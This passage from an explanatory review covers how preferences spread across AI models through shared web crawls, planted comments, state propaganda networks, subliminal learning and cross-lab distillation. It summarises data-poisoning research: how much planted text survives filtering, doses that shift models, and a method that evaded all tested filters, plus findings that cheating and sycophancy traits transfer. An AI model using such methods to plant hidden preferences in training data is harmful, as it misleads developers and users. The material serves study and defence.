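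On some questions, models may agree because one answer has better support. PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* reports that Grok largely agreed with GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on disputed factual claims. The models were also less confident about the origin of life, which scientists have not settled. One would expect this if each model were responding to the strength of the evidence.

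Evidence settles only part of most political issues. It can show that carbon emissions warm the planet, but not how much people should pay to reduce them. Opinions on the death penalty or gender-inclusive language depend even more on values, so agreement between models on these topics is stronger evidence of shared training text or similar aims among developers. In the study by Trhlik and colleagues, rankings were most stable for world events such as nuclear war or a cure for Alzheimer's disease, on which almost everyone would agree. They were among the least stable for human lives in different regions, where a shared bias would matter most.

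## Preferences planted in a web crawl that many developers use

Overlapping training text could explain many of the agreements described so far without anyone having planned them. It could also spread a planted preference to many developers' models at once. For that to happen, the planted text has to pass each developer's filters and still affect the model at the end of training.

### One crawl behind many training sets

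Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, copies public web pages and gives the copies away. Its archive holds more than 300 billion pages, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. Graf and colleagues report that it supplies about 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, the collection behind the Olmo 3 models, and all the documents in two other open collections, DCLM and FineWeb. Newer collections also use the archive, such as *CuraWeb* (2026), which starts from the crawls of 2013 to 2024. Developers also reuse one another's work. For example, Ettinger and colleagues built part of Dolma 3 from pages that the DCLM team had already converted to plain text.

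Developers who start from the same archive still end up with different training sets, because they discard most of it. Ettinger and colleagues cut 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion, or less than 4%, by removing duplicates and poor-quality pages. FineWeb's developers and Dolma 3's also used different programs to separate a page's text from its code, as *FineWeb2* (2025) describes. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) found that changing only this program changed which pages passed the same filters.

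A claim planted on many pages can reach two developers even if their training sets share few of those pages. If the claim is on 10,000 pages and each developer independently keeps 4% of them, each trains on about 400 copies, but only about 16 of the pages are in both training sets.

Outsiders know much less about the data behind commercial models. Graf and colleagues warn that the major laboratories' crawlers may cover different pages from Common Crawl's, and that their filters may differ too. One indirect test of whether a distinctive text was in a model's training data is to see whether the model can complete it. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, applied this test to Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data Meta has not released. Given the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, the model reproduced the rest almost word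 for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times before the model's training cutoff.

The same test failed for Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or each may have appeared too few times for the model to memorise it. A page's presence in Common Crawl does not show that a particular model trained on it.

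### How much planted text would survive

Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that a stranger adds to a public comment section would end up in a training set. They assumed the stranger has no access to any developer's data and cannot know which pages a crawler will visit. To avoid interfering with real websites, they replaced comments in copies of pages from a late-2025 crawl. They then ran the copies through the text extraction and filtering used for Dolma 3.

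Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% carried comments, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction. Only 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments then passed the filters. Basic rules on matters such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of them, a check for English 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality score 47.1% of what was left. The chance that planted text on a random crawled page reaches the training set is therefore

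0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Earlier research on planting text in pretraining data concentrated on Wikipedia, which makes up only 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents. Because the crawl is so large, even a 0.13% chance per page could affect more documents than that. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering. If pages with comments pass the filters about as often as other pages, planted comments could be in about 2.4% of the final documents (3.4% × 71.9%).

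That figure is an upper bound, because it assumes that someone posts on every page with comments and that every post appears. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only about 23% of such pages accepted comments from people without an account. Counting only those pages lowers the upper bound to about 0.55%, which is still well above Wikipedia's share. Moderators and spam filters would lower it further, but how much can't be measured from stored copies of pages.

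Wikipedia also has more influence than its number of documents suggests, because developers often give it extra weight in training. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied a group of volunteers who had made 125 sourced edits about animal welfare within Wikipedia's rules. Further training on the edited passages lowered a small Llama model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on animal-welfare text from 11.9 to 8.4. After training on unrelated Wikipedia text instead, it was 12.4. Brazilek and colleagues did not test whether the model's answers changed, and other text about animal welfare might have had the same effect.

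A real campaign would not need to reach every comment section, but planting a preference may take far more documents than planting a backdoor. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which 250 documents were enough to implant a backdoor, whatever the size of the model, and estimate that getting that many into a training set would take attempts on 100,000 to a million pages. A backdoor's trigger phrase rarely appears elsewhere, but a claim that one car brand is better than another has to compete with everything else on the web about both brands.

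But planted preferences are harder to remove. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, a backdoor's trigger phrase survived in 6.7% of documents and strings of random characters in about 1%, but the claim that one brand was better, which reads like an ordinary opinion, survived in 65%.

Advertisements did not work as a way to plant preferences in Common Crawl, because it saves a page's code as the server sends it, without running the scripts that fetch advertisements. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the crawl and found no text advertisements. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that runs scripts, most of the advertisements appeared, but only inside frames that keep their content separate from the page. None of the text outside the frames came from advertisers.

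DFRLab found that scripts also kept a political campaign out of the crawl. The websites of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, use scripts to load their articles, so Common Crawl archived empty pages. Press releases on the same network loaded without scripts, and Llama 3.1 could reproduce one of them almost word for word.

### What the planted text did to trained models

Graf and colleagues tested whether surviving text would affect a model by pretraining models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They mixed short texts that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna into ordinary web text. The planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens.

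For each pair of brands, 20 new questions tested whether a model gave a higher probability to an answer praising the favoured brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models without planted text did so 51% to 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added, averaged over the three pairs. The last column is the share of the base model's shift that remained after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on clean data.

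| Parameters | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | After SFT, 0.1% | Share remaining, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

Planted text clearly shifted the base models, but SFT removed most of the shift, especially in the larger ones. At the lowest dose, the initial shift was smaller, and the two largest models kept 14% and 21% of it after SFT. With so few questions, shifts of one to three points could be chance. When the planted text looked like ordinary prose instead of a labelled dialogue, the largest base model still moved by 18 points, but no measurable shift remained after SFT.

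Whether the effect would reach a commercial model depends partly on whether it is driven by the planted text's share of the training text or by the number of copies. The larger models trained on more text, so the same share meant more copies. If each planted text was about 50 tokens long, the 709-million-parameter model at the lowest dose trained on about 5,700 copies, and the smallest model at the middle dose trained on about 5,200. Their shifts were similar (11.1 and 9.5 points), although the planted share differed tenfold. This suggests that the number of copies matters more, but the models also differed in size, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

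A campaign would need about 1.2 million surviving comments to make up 0.001% of a 5.9-trillion-token training set like Olmo 3's, but it might need only thousands if a fixed number of copies is enough.

Graf and colleagues trained models far smaller than today's leading ones. They also stopped at SFT, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that a planted leaning was still measurable after direct preference optimization (DPO). More importantly for algorithmic monoculture, all of Graf and colleagues' models used the same filters and SFT recipe. Nobody has had two developers train separately on the same crawl with a preference planted in it, each using its own filters and post-training, and checked whether both models picked it up. The claim that one crawl could give competing companies' models the same planted preference therefore rests on combining separate findings.

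The effect of planted text can depend on how often it is repeated and when it appears in training. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) added test questions and their answers to the pretraining data of a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Four repetitions raised the model's score on those questions by about 1 percentage point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19. The model forgot much of what it had learned early in training, so text that came later had more influence.

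The effect of a planted claim also depends on how much text contradicts it. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued pretraining Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 well-known facts. When 10% of the texts gave a false version, the models chose it 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, they chose it 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more they usually chose it. Accurate text would probably outweigh a planted claim about a well-covered subject, but an obscure subject may have little competing text.

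### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known campaign suspected of targeting many chatbots at once. Its websites republish posts from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts more than 15 million articles since June 2023, on 88 sites in 47 languages, and about 18,000 new ones a day. The Decoder reported that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 daily visitors, which fits the suspicion that the articles are meant for crawlers and search engines.

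*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), published in March 2025, reports an audit by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, about 15 false claims that the Moscow-based network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their responses. According to DW, they corrected the claims in less than half of their responses and declined to answer in the rest.

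Part of that 33% comes from how the testers asked. DW reports that they put each claim to the chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to obtain the falsehood. Few ordinary users would make the third kind. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a lower rate of 24% for claims from the network, even though it also counts non-answers as failures. The March rate would have been over 50% if counted the same way.

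Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute the idea that the network had manipulated, or "groomed", the chatbots. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok in two cities, four times in each, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while treating the claim as doubtful. Nearly all of these citations came in answers to very specific questions that reliable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to these gaps in coverage, known as data voids.

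These two explanations are compatible, since a network that publishes 18,000 articles a day will fill many gaps whether or not that is its aim. The study also provides more evidence about search than about training. A chatbot that cites a Pravda page has usually found it in a web search, whereas one that learned a false claim in pretraining could repeat it without citing anything.

The timing also suggests that search was the main cause of the early results. DFRLab found only 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl in November 2024, four months before the NewsGuard audit. Chatbots that repeated the network's claims in English can hardly have learned them from those pages. They could have learned them from pages in other languages, the original Russian sources or a company's own crawl, but live search is a simpler explanation.

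Two tests from 2026 found very different failure rates, apparently because the subjects in one had little reliable coverage. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), six chatbots with web access answered 30 questions about recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. They debunked about three quarters of the stories and failed less often than the first page of results from ordinary search engines.

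*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) deliberately tested models on data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers, though many of these answers attributed the claim to Russian officials or questioned it. Claude presented such a claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%. Mistral's answers about a village that Russia had not captured ranged from stating flatly that Russia had captured it to saying there was no evidence that it had.

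GDI also tried removing 191 sites from Claude's search results. Before the removal, these sites appeared in the searches behind 30 of 34 answers. Afterward they appeared in the searches behind only 1, but about as many answers agreed with the claims. The sample is too small to rule out an improvement. It is also possible that the removal made little difference because the same claims had reached sites that were not on the list.

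Live search can therefore produce the same false answer in several companies' chatbots even if their training data doesn't overlap. A company can stop using a website as soon as it identifies the problem, but a claim learned in pretraining may remain until the company trains a new model.

### Evidence that crawled text changes a model's opinions

The Pravda network could have more influence through training in the future. DFRLab found that the network's English-language site had about 40,000 pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, roughly a thousand times as many as a year earlier. DFRLab expects these pages to skew future models, but has not shown that they do. Llama 3.1's training data ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles. The pages make up less than one in seven million of the archive's pages, although they may be a large share of its pages on some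 narrow subjects.

Some developers already remove websites known to plant such content. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering out domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network's. Blocking domains works best when a campaign owns its websites. It would not remove comments planted across thousands of ordinary sites, or articles that other websites have copied.

Copying of this kind has made Chinese state media widespread in training data. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open collection derived from Common Crawl, for long passages from state-scripted and state-curated news. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government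 or news domains.

Waight and colleagues also found signs of this text in commercial models. Given the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, the models correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX no more often. The companies therefore probably trained on such text, though not necessarily from Common Crawl.

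To test its effect, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on Chinese news that the government had scripted, then gave the model ordinary English-language post-training. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, so the subject matter alone did not explain the result. The leaning remained strong after post-training, unlike the brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' largest models. This may be because the articles came at the end of pretraining, or because Llama 2 had seen little other Chinese text.

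Commercial models fit the same pattern. In a blind comparison, Waight and colleagues found that annotators rated answers to questions about China's leaders and institutions as more favourable in Chinese than in English 75.3% of the time. Chinese text in general may be more favourable to China, so state-scripted text is not the only possible cause. The state presumably wrote most of its articles for human readers, so this is not strictly a planted preference. Still, the finding is better evidence than the Pravda audits that web text can shift several companies' models through training.

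Training data can also become one-sided because other publishers leave. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, traced government-funded and government-run news outlets in FineWeb. These outlets supplied only 0.19% of its English pages in 2025, down from 0.36% in 2013. But the share of those pages that came from outlets under state control, rather than editorially independent ones such as the BBC, rose from 39% to 93%. (With an older classification of the outlets, it rose from 33% to 82%.) The share jumped after 2024 mainly because independent outlets had blocked crawlers. In languages with few web pages, state media can make up much more of the data, reaching 17.8% of Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual version.

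## Preferences passed between model families through training data

Filtering a crawl can remove pages that promote a brand or a government, but a model can also acquire a preference through subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait. The first experiments suggested that this happens only between copies of the same model, which would prevent preferences from passing between companies this way. Experiments from 2026 show that it can also happen between unrelated models. The effect is usually weak when the data consists of numbers and often strong when it consists of ordinary language or selected preference pairs.

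### The original experiment

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Feng, Springer and colleagues describe the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). The teacher model has a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) to love owls. It then continues short lists such as 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, and a program discards every reply that contains anything but numbers. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the system prompt, and trains on the remaining sequences. Afterwards it often names the owl as its favourite animal. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the result for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, though the size of the effect differs somewhat.

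The strength of the effect depends on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher told to love cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when training could change all of its weights, and 87% of the time when training left the original weights alone and adjusted only a very small set of added ones. With 500,000 sequences, both methods transferred the preference strongly.

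Copies of a model can pass on a tendency to cheat as well as a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), the teacher was a Qwen model altered to cheat at a computer chess game. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model without this training.

But the preference for owls did not transfer when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the numbers and a Qwen model trained on them.

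### Why a shared starting point helps

The usual explanation for this failure is that the two models had different initializations (the random weights a model has before pretraining), so corresponding weights came to serve different functions.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how training on numbers can pass on a preference for owls. Suppose the model's choice of numbers depends on 2a + b, and its preference for owls depends on a alone. Raising the teacher's a by 1 increases its preference for owls and also raises 2a + b by 2. The student starts with the teacher's original weights and is trained only to match the teacher's numbers. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the output, so a rises twice as fast as b. The student matches the teacher's numbers once a has risen by 0.8 and b by 0.4, because 2 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 2. Its preference for owls has then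 risen by 0.8, although the training data never mentioned owls.

In another company's model, the liking for owls might depend on a − 2b instead. The same training raises a by 0.8 and b by 0.4, so the liking changes by 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. This student learns the numbers just as well but acquires no preference for owls.

The same reasoning applies to a model with billions of weights, as long as the changes are small. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that records how much each weight affects each output on the training data. The teacher's outputs shift by JΔ. If training minimises the squared difference between the two models' outputs, the student's first step points in the direction JᵀJΔ. Its overlap with the teacher's change is

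Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

The first step cannot move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the data is about, because a square is never negative. Feng and colleagues repeated a demonstration of this with small image classifiers. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits and had three spare outputs that meant nothing. A student with the same initialization was trained only to match the spare outputs on images of random noise, and it could then recognise digits.

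The argument does not guarantee that every trait transfers. For example, a preference for leopards did not pass reliably between copies of Qwen2.5-7B. It also does not show that a shared initialization is necessary, since two unrelated models could use their weights in partly similar ways.

### Transfer between models that share less

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested what a teacher and student need to have in common. They used two families of small research models, Pythia and OLMo, which include versions that differ in initialization, in the order of the pretraining data or in the corpus itself. (Some published Pythia models that should have differed in initialization turned out to share it, so the researchers trained two replacements.)

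The researchers fine-tuned each teacher to favour an animal, collected number sequences from it and trained students on them. They trained control students on numbers that the same model generated before it had the preference. They measured the probability that each student assigned to the animal's name in sentences about favourites.

An average over hundreds of training settings could hide a few that worked, so Tang and colleagues counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control student. To estimate how many would pass this test by chance, they shuffled the student and control labels 20,000 times. The last column of the table gives the median gain over the matching control, in percentage points, among the students that passed.

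| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same initialization, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: different initialization, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
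| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred under every condition, so it requires none of these shared properties. Across architectures, 774 students passed, compared with at most 229 (about 4% of the students) in 95% of the shuffles. But the effect is small. The medians include only students that passed, so only about 7% of the cross-architecture students both passed and gained more than 2.5 points. In Pythia, the strongest transfers between different models often required training the student for so long that it became worse at predicting ordinary text.

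The OLMo results are most relevant to models from separate companies, which do not share an initialization but may share a web crawl. Sharing a corpus raised the pass rate from 37% to 48%, while sharing an initialization left it at 37%. This could mean that models trained on the same pages are slightly more influenced by each other's output, but one set of small models is weak evidence for it.

Feng and colleagues found a similar contrast in larger models already trained as assistants. They trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model told to love cats. The Qwen student then named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student named it in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one run, but a smaller version of the experiment with two runs per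 student showed the same gap.

Part of that gap may come from Llama itself. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Llama students barely changed even after training on 10,000 number sequences from a copy of their own model. They did acquire the preference when the researchers trained only the part of the model that converts tokens into lists of numbers. Tang and colleagues also found that some models pass on preferences more readily than they acquire them. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. A failed transfer from one model to another therefore doesn't rule out transfer in the other direction, or between either of them and a third.

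Transfer between different models was much more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's token probabilities instead of its text. The student continued ordinary passages, and training moved its probability for each next token towards the teacher's. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Pythia and OLMo models. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the unrelated teacher had more effect than a teacher made from the student's own base model.

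This result is easier to explain than the one with numbers. The passages did not mention bears, but bear-related words appeared among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as before, and the student could learn from that. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the calculation, transfer dropped sharply, and there was almost none from the smallest Pythia model to the next size up. The method also requires access to the teacher's probabilities and a vocabulary of tokens that largely matches the student's.

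### Why words cross between families more easily than numbers

A number can be strongly linked to an animal in one model but not at all in another. In Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers*, telling Qwen2.5-7B that it loves the number 23 raised the probability that it would name the cat as its favourite animal from 1% to 90%. Nothing in ordinary language connects 23 with cats, so there is no reason to expect the same link in Llama.

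Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its answers in a particular direction. The researchers found that a system prompt about loving cats has nearly the same effect as adding such a vector, and that a student trained on the teacher's number sequences learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the sequences, the student acquired almost no preference.

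On this account, adding the cat vector makes any model talk about cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in a way specific to that model. Only the second effect appears in the number sequences. A copy of the teacher can reproduce the changed numbers by learning the cat vector, but a different model has to reproduce them in some other way, which may not involve cats.

Blank and colleagues tested this by checking whether a model's own vector for a trait helped it predict another model's output. OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting number sequences from a Qwen model with the same trait, as the account implies, but made no difference when it predicted text in which the Qwen model openly expressed the trait. The test is therefore stronger evidence that a trait's effect on numbers is specific to a model than that its effect on words is shared between models.

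A single steering vector seems to capture only part of what a student model learns from its teacher. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network, and a student partly learned to do so from unrelated text. On familiar kinds of input, the best single steering vector explained 39% of the variation and the student 38%. On inputs that fell between the training examples, the vector explained 11% and the student 29%.

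*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that words carry preferences between families. The researchers instructed a Gemma model to favour a particular subject, then trained student models on its answers to everyday requests, which did not openly mention that subject. When the subject was Ronald Reagan, a Llama student named him in 74% of its answers about favourites, and a Qwen student did so in 96%. For Catholicism, the figures were 40% and 12%. Students trained on answers from a Gemma model without a favourite never named either. The researchers also showed that someone could use this effect to plant a preference on purpose, and that none of the data filters they tried reliably prevented it.

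Answers in ordinary language can suggest a subject without naming it. When asked what people forget for a party, a teacher model told to favour the United Kingdom included "bin liners" in one answer, where an American would have written "trash bags". Any model trained on enough British and American text can pick up that association. For this reason, *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes a similar experiment as not strictly subliminal.

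Feng and colleagues measured how much such hints matter in the data about Catholicism. About one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". A second judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rejected about half of a sample of these answers, but only 2% of answers without such words. When they generated new answers and had Gemini filter them, students named Catholicism about half as often. Each setting was run only once, but the result suggests that much of the transfer came from wording that a more sensitive reader could notice.

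If preferences pass between model families through shared associations, a trait without such associations should not pass between them, even through ordinary language. Skill at counting letters is one such trait, because no choice of words suggests it in the way that "reverence" suggests a religion. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters and collected its answers to unrelated everyday requests. Another copy of Qwen trained on these answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% on letter-counting questions. A model from Nvidia's Nemotron family trained on the same answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on counting. A preference for a brand is more like the religion example, because a brand has well-known associations with certain users, places and qualities.

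### Selected preference pairs

A preference can pass between model families even when the teacher writes none of the training text. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) selected pairs from an existing preference dataset that leaned slightly towards a chosen trait. Students trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) acquired the trait. Some favoured an animal, and others answered in a language that did not appear in the data. The effect also occurred in students from other model families.

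The explanation rests on a regularity in how language models assign probabilities. To a good approximation,

log P(answer | instruction, request) ≈ φ(instruction) · ψ(request, answer)

where φ and ψ are long lists of numbers, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. An instruction to love owls shifts φ in some direction, and nearly every answer lies slightly along that direction or slightly against it, whatever it is about.

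A single pair has little effect, but the effects of many pairs that push in the same direction add up. Suppose each selected pair pushes a student towards owls by 0.05 on average, and in any unrelated direction by a random amount of about 1. Over 25,000 pairs, the pushes towards owls add up to 1,250, while the random pushes mostly cancel out, leaving about √25,000, or 158.

Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain why this could work across families. If ψ is roughly the same in every model, a pair that leans towards owls for one model also leans that way for another. Number sequences don't transfer preferences between families as easily as sentences do, so the assumption can't hold equally well for all text. It is more plausible for ordinary answers, whose meaning every model has learned from similar human writing.

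*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports that sycophancy and harmful behaviour transferred between model families through training data. An OLMo model with 1 billion parameters was the only model used to select the training pairs, yet four other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, showed more of the chosen trait after training on those pairs than after training on random ones.

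A judge model's ordinary verdicts might add up in the same way if each is biased very slightly towards the judge's preferences on other matters. This would be consistent with the 8-point shift towards GPT-4o's preferred brands in Parikh's test of Tülu 3. However, the bias is far less consistent in ordinary verdicts than in pairs that researchers selected for it, and nobody has measured whether it is enough to shift a model's preferences.

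### Dilution

In nearly all of these experiments, the student trained on a small dataset in which every example came from the teacher or had been selected for the trait. A developer's training data is far larger and comes from many sources.

The few tests that mixed affected answers with ordinary ones suggest that dilution weakens the effect considerably. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 affected answers among 5,000 had about as much influence as 4,000 among 10,000, so the share of affected answers mattered, not their number. Feng and colleagues found that mixing weakened transfer with every training method they tested. Below a certain share, the student answered as if it had never seen the affected answers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, which is mainly about a tool for reading hidden traits from data, reports the same pattern for number sequences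 in sets of 10,000 examples.

Subliminal transfer through pretraining looks unlikely if it depends on the share of the training text that carries the preference. Ten thousand number sequences of about 40 tokens each would make up roughly one part in 15 million of Olmo 3's pretraining text. Openly worded claims seem to remain effective when more diluted. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, such claims shifted base models when they made up only 0.001% of the tokens (one part in 100,000).

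Fine-tuning data is a more plausible route because there is much less of it. Ten thousand examples would be about 0.5% of the 2.15 million that Olmo 3's developers used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). That is still far below the shares that had clear effects in the mixing tests, but one teacher model can write a much larger share of a developer's data. Dubiński and colleagues point out that real distillation data may also refer openly to the trait, which could make transfer stronger than in their experiments. They did not test this, and the mixing tests so far have used thousands of examples, while developers use millions.

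## Which developers train on whose output, and how far a preference could travel

A preference can spread from one company's models to another's through training data only if the second company trains on the first one's output. Published recipes and recent accusations show that many companies do this, but they rarely show how much of the training data comes from any one outside model.

### Outside models in published recipes

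The Allen Institute for AI trained its models on output from OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek models, according to its open recipes. Mixing in other data does little to dilute an outside model's preferences when that model writes about half of the preferred answers in a training stage, as Qwen3-32B did for Olmo 3.

Most commercial developers don't publish whose output they train on. Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, interviewed 29 people from 14 US organisations in 2024, including 19 who worked on generative AI. These developers routinely used one model to write training data for another, sometimes for pretraining, or to score its answers. They checked the data mostly by reading samples, which would rarely reveal a slight preference. If one answer in 200 contains a hint of the preference, someone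 who reads 50 answers has a 78% chance of seeing none. The interviews don't show how often the two models came from different companies.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about their rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI accuse several Chinese companies of collecting their models' output without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much larger numbers:

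| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic also accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, but gives no count. An earlier letter to US senators put Alibaba's total at nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). That period overlaps with the one in the table, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice.

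Not every exchange becomes a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. But even 2% of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would outnumber the 2.15 million examples that Olmo 3's developers used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Anthropic says transcripts from Claude helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Olmo 3 learned from Qwen3-32B, which belongs to an earlier generation, so these disclosures do not connect Claude to Olmo 3. A developer that trains on a newer Qwen model's answers might pick up some of Claude's preferences indirectly.

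The companies mainly wanted examples of reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Such text seldom contains an opinion on running shoes, but it often involves choosing a cloud service or a programming library. Claude's use as a judge may matter more for preferences unrelated to software. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi all had Claude grade answers. GPT-4o did the same for Tülu 3, which may have shifted that model's choice of brands.

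OpenAI has published smaller numbers. It counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July 2026, and 15,000 suspicious users by the time it stopped the activity, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but published no evidence for this. Just Security reports that OpenAI had earlier told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees wrote code to gain access to American models.

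China's Commerce Ministry rejected the US allegations on 9 September, saying that they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state-run Global Times in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). When US officials said that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 model from an American one, researchers objected that there was no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

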